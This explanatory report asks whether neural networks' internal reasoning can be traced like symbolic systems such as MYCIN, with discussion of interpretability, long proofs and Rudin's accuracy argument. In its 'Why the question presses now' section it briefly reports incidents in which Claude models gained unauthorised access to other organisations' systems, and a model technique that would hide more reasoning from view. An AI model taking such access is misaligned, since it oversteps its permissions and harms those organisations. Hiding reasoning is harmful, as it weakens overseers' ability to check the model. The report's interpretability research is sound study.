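# Can the internal reasoning of neural networks be made as traceable as symbolic logic?

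## Symbolic systems, neural networks and interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which compute by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A network's builders choose its size and how it learns, but training determines how it processes an input, so they do not know in advance what method it will use and often do not know afterwards either. Many earlier AI programs were symbolic, meaning that they stored facts and rules a person could read. For any answer, they could print out which facts and rules had led to it. A record like this, of the steps a system took from input to output, is called a trace.

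Whether interpretability researchers can produce traces of that quality for neural networks is a question with several parts, because a trace can be readable but wrong about what the system did, or accurate but too long for anyone to check. In this report, a system is traceable if it has a trace that passes six tests, each to a stated degree: readable steps, explicit links between them, faithfulness to the actual computation, uniqueness, completeness and brevity.

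### One task, done both ways

*Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes two traditions in AI. Programs in the logic-inspired tradition apply rules of inference to symbolic expressions. In the brain-inspired tradition, simulated networks learn from data by changing the strengths of their connections. Researchers have tried both approaches on a small puzzle about families, which makes it a good example for comparing them.

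Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, give 104 questions of the form "who are Colin's aunts?" (Margaret and Jennifer, in this case.)

A symbolic system for the task needs facts, rules, and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts. If father(James, Colin) means that James is the father of Colin, the part of the system that finds Jennifer might look like this:

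```
father(James, Colin)
sister(Jennifer, James)
aunt(A, B) ← father(C, B), sister(A, C)
```

The last line is the rule that A is an aunt of B if some C is the father of B and A is a sister of C. To answer the question about Colin, the engine sets B to Colin, searches the facts for his father and finds James, then searches for a sister of James and finds Jennifer. Margaret is Colin's aunt by marriage, the wife of his mother's brother, so finding her requires a second rule. The engine can produce a trace of its reasoning by logging each match as it makes it.

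A program can learn such rules from examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Four years after Hinton's paper, Quinlan gave the same puzzle to a program called FOIL in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. In each of 20 trials, FOIL learned from a random 100 of the 104 cases and was tested on the other four. It got 78 of 80 right, while Hinton's network got 7 of 8 over two runs. Eight answers are too few to rank the two methods. But FOIL's learned rules have the same form as the one above, which shows that learning from examples does not by itself make a system opaque.

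Hinton's network contains no such rules. It consists of units, or neurons, in layers, with connections running from each layer to the next. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Every unit has an activation, the number it computes for the input at hand. Unit $j$ multiplies the activation $y_i$ of each unit below it by the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection between them, adds up the results, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

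$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

The bottom layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and 12 relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, the experimenter switches on the units for Colin and "has aunt". Activations spread upward through three intermediate layers, of 12, 12 and 6 units, to 24 output units, one per person. In the trained network, the output units for Margaret and Jennifer come on.

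Training sets the weights. Hinton started from small random values and used back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. After 1,500 passes through the 100 training cases, the correct output units always had activations above 0.8 and all the others stayed below 0.2.

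The network stores everything it has learned about families in about 600 unlabelled weights. Six units in the second layer encode the person in the question, and Hinton could interpret three of them: one separates English from Italian people, one tracks a person's generation, and one tracks their branch of the family. Neither generation nor branch appears in the training data. Hinton had made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large. Without that step, the network needed only 573 training passes.

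This network represents Colin as a pattern of activation over six units, and it uses the same six units to represent the other 23 people. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts such schemes with local representation, which gives each entity its own unit and is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge. But distributed representation has a large practical advantage. Bengio and colleagues point out that if Tuesday and Thursday have similar patterns, they will have similar effects on the rest of the network, so much of what it learns about one carries over to the other. The overlap that makes the network generalise also makes it hard to interpret. Hinton recognised this difficulty at the time, writing that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a huge number of statistical "laws"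 that took heavy computation to yield a prediction.

### The transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each token. Each layer then adds to these lists. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* around this running total, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back into it, so the stream works as a shared memory.

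Each layer has two kinds of component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention step. (The formula leaves out a rescaling operation.)

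The attention term is the sum of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a "query" for each position, and a "key" and a "value" for each position it could draw on. These are short lists of numbers derived from the stream. The head compares the query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and writes the weighted average of the values back into the stream. In "Colin's aunt is", a head could bring information about Colin to the last word, where the model has to produce a name.

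A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list of numbers at that position by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the layer's neurons. Barez and colleagues distinguish roughly between attention heads, which route and combine information, and MLP layers, which transform it and often retrieve facts.

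After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again to get the next one.

The stream at any layer equals the starting list plus the contributions of every component so far, which makes the computation easier to take apart. But this breakdown is far from an explanation, because each contribution depends on what earlier components added and is itself a long list of unlabelled numbers. The family-tree network had the same problem with unlabelled numbers, on a vastly smaller scale.

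### What mechanistic interpretability adds

Some interpretability methods, known as input attribution, score each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. A saliency map, for example, estimates how sensitive an image classifier's prediction is to each pixel. Applied to Hinton's network, such a method would correctly identify the units for "Colin" and "has aunt" as important, but it wouldn't show how the network got from there to Margaret and Jennifer. Barez and colleagues also warn that different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that researchers have found some methods to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

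Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation between a network's input and output. Under the survey's definition, a mechanistic study must examine the model's internals and back its causal claims with interventions, which means changing something inside the model, such as an activation, and observing the effect on the output. In his paper, Hinton imagined a unit that would be a simple candidate for such a study. It turns on when the person in the question is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, and it then pushes the answer towards old people. To test whether a real unit plays this role, a researcher could set its activation to zero and check whether the network's answers no longer reflect the person's age.

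The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" is not quite settled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reserves the term for work on how a model solves a general class of problems, and treats the question of why it made one particular decision as a separate thread of research. Both matter for traceability. A symbolic system has a general rule for aunts, and it derives a particular answer, Jennifer, by applying that rule. An equally good trace of a network would need reusable parts like that rule and a record of which parts operated on a given input. The paper divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

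In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, an analogy that has shaped how many people in the field think about the task. Compiling turns readable source code into binary instructions and usually removes the variable names, so anyone trying to understand the binary has to work out what each location in memory stands for. In the analogy, a network's weights are the instructions and its activations are the memory. Olah is somewhat encouraged that people do eventually understand very large binaries, and expects networks to be at least as hard. The analogy is imperfect because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code. Whether such code could be written, at a length a person could read, is a large part of what is in dispute.

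People were doing this kind of work long before it had a name. Hinton interpreted his six units in 1986. In the early 1990s Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on strings that either obeyed or broke a simple grammar. Such networks process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry activations over from each step to the next. Giles and colleagues reported that they could extract the grammar from the network, both during and after training, without knowing it beforehand. Extractions of this kind yield finite automata, which are tables of states and the moves between them, so there was already a way to get from weights to a symbolic program for very small networks. During the 2010s researchers began to picture what the units of image networks respond to and to test what information a layer's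 activations hold. The current programme took shape when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that networks consist of features (patterns of activation that stand for one recognisable thing) joined by weights into circuits. They called their claims speculative, but after working out how an image network detects curves, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Work on language models followed, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

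### Why the question presses now

People now leave AI systems to work for long stretches without reviewing each step. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is a symbolic derivation in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every inference, so nobody had to trace the network to check it. Most work that people give to models has no such checker. Anthropic has also published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A list of the models' actions in those incidents may not explain how they came to take them.

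Models also do more reasoning that they do not write down. A transformer can do only so much computation for each token, so on hard problems a model writes out intermediate results and takes them back in as input, as Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains. This chain of thought gives readers something like a trace in ordinary words. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model would leave less of that reasoning visible. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

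A small experiment suggests how much of a model's computation can be missing from its written answer. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra a text file of raw colour values from a picture 100 pixels wide and 150 high. They didn't mention the picture's dimensions or that it showed a playing card, and they told the model to use no tools except to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that it was the jack of spades, and did so again when they squeezed the picture to 94 pixels wide. The first answer mentioned a white background, a grey border and a figure repeated upside down, but didn't explain how the model had arranged the numbers into rows. One card is weak evidence for any general claim about what models can compute without showing their working.

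## What makes a symbolic derivation traceable

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and which antibiotics to treat them with. It worked from several hundred rules that its programmers had written with physicians, and it could explain its conclusions during and after a consultation. Its explanations are a useful model of a trace, partly because one of the people who worked on them later documented what they lacked.

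### A diagnosis and its trace

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation about an unidentified bacterium. A slightly simplified version of the reasoning looks like this:

| Line | Conclusion | Where it comes from | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative | Doctor's answer | 1.0 |
| 2 | The bacterium is rod-shaped | Doctor's answer | 1.0 |
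| 3 | The patient did not catch the infection in hospital | Doctor's answer | 1.0 |
| 4 | The bacterium is facultative (it grows with or without oxygen) | Rule 027 | 0.8 |
| 5 | It belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae | Rule 037, from lines 1–4 | 0.64 |
| 6 | The sample came from a normally sterile site | Rule 189 | 1.0 |
| 7 | It is *E. coli* | Rule 003, from lines 4, 5 and 6 | 0.58 |

Every rule has a strength between 0 and 1, which MYCIN multiplies by the certainty of the rule's weakest premise:

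$$\text{certainty of conclusion} = \text{strength of rule} \times \min(\text{certainties of premises})$$

Rule 037 has a strength of 0.8 and its weakest premise, line 4, has a score of 0.8, so line 5 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rule 003 has a strength of 0.9 and applies to every member of the family whose oxygen needs match, so other species get the same score until further rules separate them.

MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify the bacterium, it tries Rule 003, which requires the bacterium's family. To find the family, it tries Rule 037, which requires knowing where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the doctor for that. Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one still open. A second WHY moves up a level to Rule 003, which requires the family. The doctor can type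 HOW to move down and see how MYCIN established a fact. It cites Rule 027 for the conclusion that the bacterium is facultative, while for the Gram stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers come from a "history tree" that MYCIN builds as it runs. The tree holds each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and the condition that made a rule fail. The tree also lets MYCIN explain conclusions it didn't reach. In one example, a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified the bacterium as streptococcus, but that rule requires a round bacterium and this one was rod-shaped.

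### The six tests

Each line of the table is a statement that a doctor can read and dispute, so the trace has readable steps. The programmers made the steps readable by composing every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and writing an English template for each function, which let MYCIN translate any rule into a sentence.

Each derived line also has explicit links to the earlier lines that serve as its premises and to the rule that justifies the step. If line 5 is wrong, then one of its four premises or Rule 037 must be wrong, so a doctor who doubts the line can check those.

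The trace is faithful because MYCIN records it during the run and the English version of Rule 037 comes from the same expression that the program executes. But according to Scott and colleagues, the explanation routines rely on the programmers' understanding of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that applies the rules, rather than reading its code. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have printed fluent explanations of things it no longer did.

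Uniqueness means that a given run has only one correct trace. There may be many ways to establish that a bacterium is *E. coli*, but in any one consultation a particular set of rules succeeded, in a particular order.

Completeness is easiest to see where several rules support one conclusion. In one of the printed examples, the doctor suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raise it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. An explanation that mentioned only the last of these, Rule 003, would be true but would omit most of the evidence. Even a complete symbolic trace doesn't settle how much credit each step deserves. MYCIN combines two supporting certainties $a$ and $b$ as $a + b(1-a)$, so a rule adds less when there is already evidence for its conclusion. Rule 003 added 0.19 here, but on its own it would have given about 0.42.

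The last test is brevity, whether a person can read and check the whole trace. Seven lines pass easily.

### Causes, licences and reasons

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that the explanations helped surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, explains that the rules left out the reasons behind them. For example, one rule stops MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nothing in MYCIN represents that reason. A doctor who knows it can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, while MYCIN has no basis for making that exception.

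The physicians' diagnostic approach was also missing, or at least hard to find. A rule about alcoholic patients first requires the patient to be over 17. This condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, but it looks the same as the rule's medical criteria. When several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, the order in which people entered them. So if a student asks why the program considered one hypothesis before another, the answer may be that the first hypothesis's rule had a lower number.

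Clancey notes that the certainty values in rules about causes of disease generally combine how strongly the evidence points to a diagnosis with how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader who sees only "0.8" can't separate the two.

These criticisms concern the reasons for the rules, which are different from what caused a step and what licensed it. The interpreter caused line 5 by executing Rule 037 and storing the result. Rule 037 licensed line 5 because it permits that conclusion from those premises. The reason for Rule 037 is whatever medical knowledge led someone to write it.

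In a rule-based program, the rule that justifies line 5 is also what causes the interpreter to write it. In a neural network, the computation that causes an answer need not justify it. Hinton's family-tree network computes every activation from its weights, and the arithmetic is correct both when it gives the right name, "Margaret", and when it gives a wrong one. Nothing in the arithmetic marks the wrong name as a mistake. A symbolic program would also give wrong answers if someone had typed "brother" instead of "sister" in its rule for aunts, but a reader could find the faulty rule.

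A rule can license a step that reaches a false conclusion. The rules of formal logic never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but Rule 037 is a medical generalisation and sometimes will. The trace states the rule, so someone can examine and reject it.

Requiring a trace to include the reasons for its rules is difficult, partly because there is no obvious place to stop. Clancey observes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding. Physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or offered slow and tentative rationalisations. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) also gave up the earlier idea that a rule's justification is an objective record of why the rule is correct. It is better seen as a design rationale, and people can construct any number of these for or against a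 rule as circumstances change.

The six tests therefore require licences but not the reasons behind them. If researchers extracted rules as clear as MYCIN's from a network, and the rules met the other tests, the network would count as traceable even if nobody knew why the rules worked. Without that knowledge, though, it would be unsuitable for teaching medicine.

### Proofs too long to read

MYCIN's traces were short because its consultations were. Other symbolic programs produce derivations that nobody could read in a lifetime.

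Suppose someone sorts the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into two groups, so that neither group contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. How far can they get? The answer is 7,824, as Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved. A computer can check in a second that a given sorting of the first 7,824 numbers works. Proving that no sorting works for 7,825 is much harder. They gave each number $i$ a variable $x_i$ that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple then yields two conditions:

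$$(x_a \lor x_b \lor x_c) \land (\bar{x}_a \lor \bar{x}_b \lor \bar{x}_c)$$

Each group must contain at least one of the three numbers. The researchers split the problem into a million cases and ran a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of such conditions. The solver found no values that satisfied them all. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores.

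The solver wrote a proof as it ran. The proof consists mostly of conditions that follow from earlier ones, ending in a contradiction. A simple program can check each step. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and someone reading 1,500 characters a minute without a break would need roughly 250,000 years to finish it. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

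Yet the steps are fairly readable. A typical one states that certain numbers can't all be placed in certain groups, and anyone who knows the notation can work out what it means. The format doesn't list which earlier conditions each step depends on, so a checker has to find them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another team regenerated the proof, at 175 terabytes, and converted it to a format that includes this information. The additions roughly doubled the proof's size, to 389 terabytes.

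The proof also omits part of what caused it. The solver's default method for splitting the problem would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours, and the team cut this to 35,000 by adjusting some constants by hand. Those constants determined which of many possible proofs the solver produced, but they don't appear in it. A mathematician doesn't need them, because they don't affect whether the conclusion follows, but someone trying to understand the solver would want them.

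There is a much shorter explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid sorting of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2 = 7825^2$$

so 7,825 can't go in either group. Anyone can check the sums in a minute. What they can't check is that those four numbers always end up in those places, which Heule and colleagues established by computer. The explanation is brief because it leaves out nearly all of the proof.

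Philosophers were discussing such cases long before 2016. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko discussed the proof that four colours are enough for any map, for which a computer had checked many cases. He held that mathematicians normally expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it, and that accepting this one meant relying partly on evidence that computers work properly, as in an experimental science. The brevity test applies a similar standard to a trace.

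Long human proofs raise the same problem. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof originally ran to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, over 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that it contains 2.05 million declarations and that Lean checks every logical step.

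Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that human authors skip many obvious steps in their proofs, while Lean needs every step, however trivial. Some omissions turn out to matter. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, as well as many smaller errors. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the new proof establishes by a different route.

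A reader can rely on the Lean version without reading its 43 million lines, but still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, estimates that this check depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proved it.

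The reader also has to trust the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, that exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a separate checker, which had an unrelated bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026). The developers soon fixed the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including con-leche, which has a computer-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, according to *Riemann con leche* by the checker's developer (Breitner, 2026).

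A proof assistant can check a result without keeping a trace. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) defends an older design that stores no proofs at all. Only the rules of inference inside the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", so any such object must have come from a valid derivation, although nobody can inspect that derivation afterwards. The post compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. Someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true loses little under this design, but it leaves no record for someone who wants to know how the program reached it.

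It also matters which process a trace is meant to describe. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written argument about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concluded that the two don't correspond. A Lean proof can be correct without supporting the written argument it supposedly translates. Similarly, a Lean proof written by AI agents shows how the theorem follows from the axioms, but it isn't a trace of the network's computation that produced it.

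### A log of every multiplication

A perfectly faithful trace of a neural network would record every number it computes, with the inputs to each operation. For one question to Hinton's network, the trace would contain just under 600 multiplications, about one for each weight, plus some additions and uses of the squashing function. It would fill about a dozen pages, and a patient person with a calculator could check it in a day or two.

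This log would be faithful and complete, and each run would produce only one. It would arguably also be short enough to pass the brevity test. But a typical line might read 0.0173 × −2.41 = −0.0417, and a reader can check this arithmetic without learning anything about Colin or aunts. The links are explicit because every number comes with its inputs, but they record only causes. So the log fails on readable steps and on licences, even when it is short enough.

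The log of a large language model's computation would also be very long. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 100 billion multiplications per token. With one 20-character line per multiplication, the log of a 1,000-token answer would take up about 2,000 terabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof.

The steps of that proof are statements about numbers and groups, but the log contains only unlabelled arithmetic. To turn the log into a trace like MYCIN's, researchers would have to group the arithmetic into larger steps with meanings. MYCIN's programmers chose its steps in advance, but a network comes with no such grouping, and more than one may fit the same log. This makes it hard to establish a unique readable description of a network, a problem symbolic systems don't have.

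### Other definitions of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency of the whole model (simulatability) from transparency of its individual components (decomposability) and of its training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and calculate its output for a given input. A symbolic model isn't necessarily simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if a model has a very large number of rules, a person can't work out its decision in their head, even if each rule is simple.

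These definitions apply to models, while the six tests apply to the trace of a single run. Nobody could hold all of MYCIN's rules in mind at once, so the whole system isn't simulatable, but a doctor can follow one consultation. "Algorithmic transparency" originally referred to the training algorithm, but the two later works use it for the procedure that takes an input to an output. The 2026 paper's definition requires the mathematical process to be fully open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights arguably qualifies, since anyone can produce the log of multiplications.

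Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person in "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if no being of that kind could ever know them all. On a strict reading, the Pythagorean triples proof is essentially opaque to humans, even though it is pure logic. The definition covers only relevant elements, so a network may be less opaque than it appears from its log if most of its multiplications make no difference to a particular answer, or if a few larger steps can stand in for them.

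Kathleen Creel's "Transparency in Complex Computational Systems" (2020) distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code carries it out, and of how the program ran on a particular occasion. The log of multiplications gives only knowledge of the particular run. MYCIN's trace also gives some knowledge of the algorithm, because Rule 037 is a general rule that will apply to other patients.

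### Which tests symbolic systems can fail

The verdicts on the three kinds of trace differ as follows:

| Test | MYCIN consultation | Pythagorean triples proof | Multiplication log of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable steps | Yes | Yes, taken one at a time | No |
| Explicit links | Yes | Yes, in the detailed format | Causes only, no licences |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes, for the deductions | Yes |
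| Uniqueness | Yes | Yes, for a given run | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes, for the rules it applied | As a proof, but not as a record of the search | Yes |
| Brevity | Yes | No | No |

A symbolic system that records its steps as it takes them passes three of the tests by construction. The links are explicit because each step applies a stated rule. The trace is faithful because it comes from the run itself, and unique because the run happened in only one way.

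Readability depends on the people who maintain the system. Clancey found that the meaning of "significance" in MYCIN gradually widened to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The program worked as before, but the word had become a poor guide to what the program was doing. Completeness depends on what the programmers record, and they often leave out whatever guides the search. Brevity depends on the problem, because the shortest known proof can be enormous even when every step follows a rule.

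A fair comparison therefore can't require a network's trace to be short when no symbolic trace for the same task would be short. Symbolic systems reliably offer meaningful steps joined by rules that a reader can challenge, and a network's arithmetic lacks both.

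## Whether transparent systems perform worse

If symbolic programs could do everything neural networks do, hardly anyone would need to trace a network, because people would run the program and read its log instead. People have long disagreed about how much performance they would lose by using symbolic programs in place of neural networks.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman stated the usual view, that accurate prediction generally takes more complex methods than the simple functions people can interpret. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replies that the conflict doesn't exist for a large class of problems. She has argued this since 2018.

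### What the claim says

Take some task, and let $F$ be all the models that anyone could build for it. Let $T$ be those whose traces a person can read and check. The cost of transparency is then

$$\text{cost} = \max_{f \in F}\, \text{accuracy}(f) \;-\; \max_{f \in T}\, \text{accuracy}(f)$$

where accuracy means accuracy on new cases. Since $T$ is part of $F$, the cost can't be negative. The dispute is about how large it is, and on which tasks. In practice nobody knows the best possible model of either kind, so experiments compare the best ones that somebody has found, and that difference can go either way.

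The answer may well differ between a table of meaningful variables, such as age and outstanding debt, and raw images, sound or text, where a single pixel or letter means very little. It also depends on which approaches are in the comparison:

| Approach | How it reaches an answer | What a reader can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Applies rules that people wrote | Every step |
| Scoring systems, small decision trees, additive models | Adds up points or follows a few branches, learned from data | Every step |
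| Large ensembles | Combines the outputs of many decision trees | Any one tree, but seldom all of them |
| Neural networks | Passes numbers through layers of learned weights | Unlabelled arithmetic |
| Hybrids | Combines a network with rules or a search | The symbolic part |

People often call both tree ensembles and neural networks black boxes, but they are hard to follow for different reasons. Each branch in an ensemble compares a named variable with a threshold, so the steps are readable and the problem is mostly that there are too many of them. In a neural network, the steps themselves aren't readable.

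### Rudin's argument

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated a call for work on explainable AI with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. It is also unclear what a chart based on real data would compare. Comparing CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would confuse a method's age with its transparency.

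The chart also implies a single fixed dataset, whereas analysts usually look at their results, repair the data and try again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Transparency improved accuracy here, which was possible because no one had already found the best transparent or opaque model.

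Rudin's explanation for such cases uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{g \in F} L(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

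The argument starts from noise in outcomes such as loan repayment, where two borrowers with identical records can end up differently, so no model can predict perfectly. Noise makes estimates of a model's error more variable and makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts move to simpler classes of model, where a larger fraction of the models are about equally good. These good models form the Rashomon set. A large Rashomon set probably contains some good models together with all the models close to them. If simple functions can approximate complex ones closely enough, at least one of these nearby models is simple, which makes it both accurate and readable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites a proof, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce large Rashomon sets.

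This makes it likely that a good simple model exists, but finding it can be computationally hard. CORELS, a program by Rudin and her collaborators, searches for the best short list of rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict that men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences will be arrested again within two years. The list has similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 inputs. But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore a good argument against buying COMPAS but provides little evidence about neural networks.

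### The FICO case

Rudin's best-known example involves networks. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that needed no separate explanation. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in full.

The data cover about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes, with 23 variables each. The model predicts whether an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. It first converts each variable into points. One variable is an external risk estimate, on which lower numbers mean more risk. The model subtracts 1.094 points if the applicant has an estimate, then adds points for each threshold the estimate is below: 0.782 for 64, 0.748 for 71, 0.595 for 76 and 0.768 for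 81. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points. An applicant with an estimate of 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.269.

The model sorts the variables into ten groups, or subscales, such as "delinquency" and "trade open time". It adds up the points in each group and turns the total into a probability of default, $r_k$. A second step combines the ten probabilities:

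$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for variable $p$, the $b$s and $\alpha$s are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in Hinton's family-tree network. The model has the form of a small neural network. Its trace is readable, and a refused applicant could dispute any line of it, because each hidden unit has a name and takes in only one to four named variables, and because the designers forced risk to rise or fall with a variable wherever lenders require that.

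The team tested each model on ten held-out portions of the data. Their model was right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular way of building tree ensembles, and 73.1% for the best ordinary neural network. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* gives 71.8% for IBM's entry, which used only six questions and won first prize.

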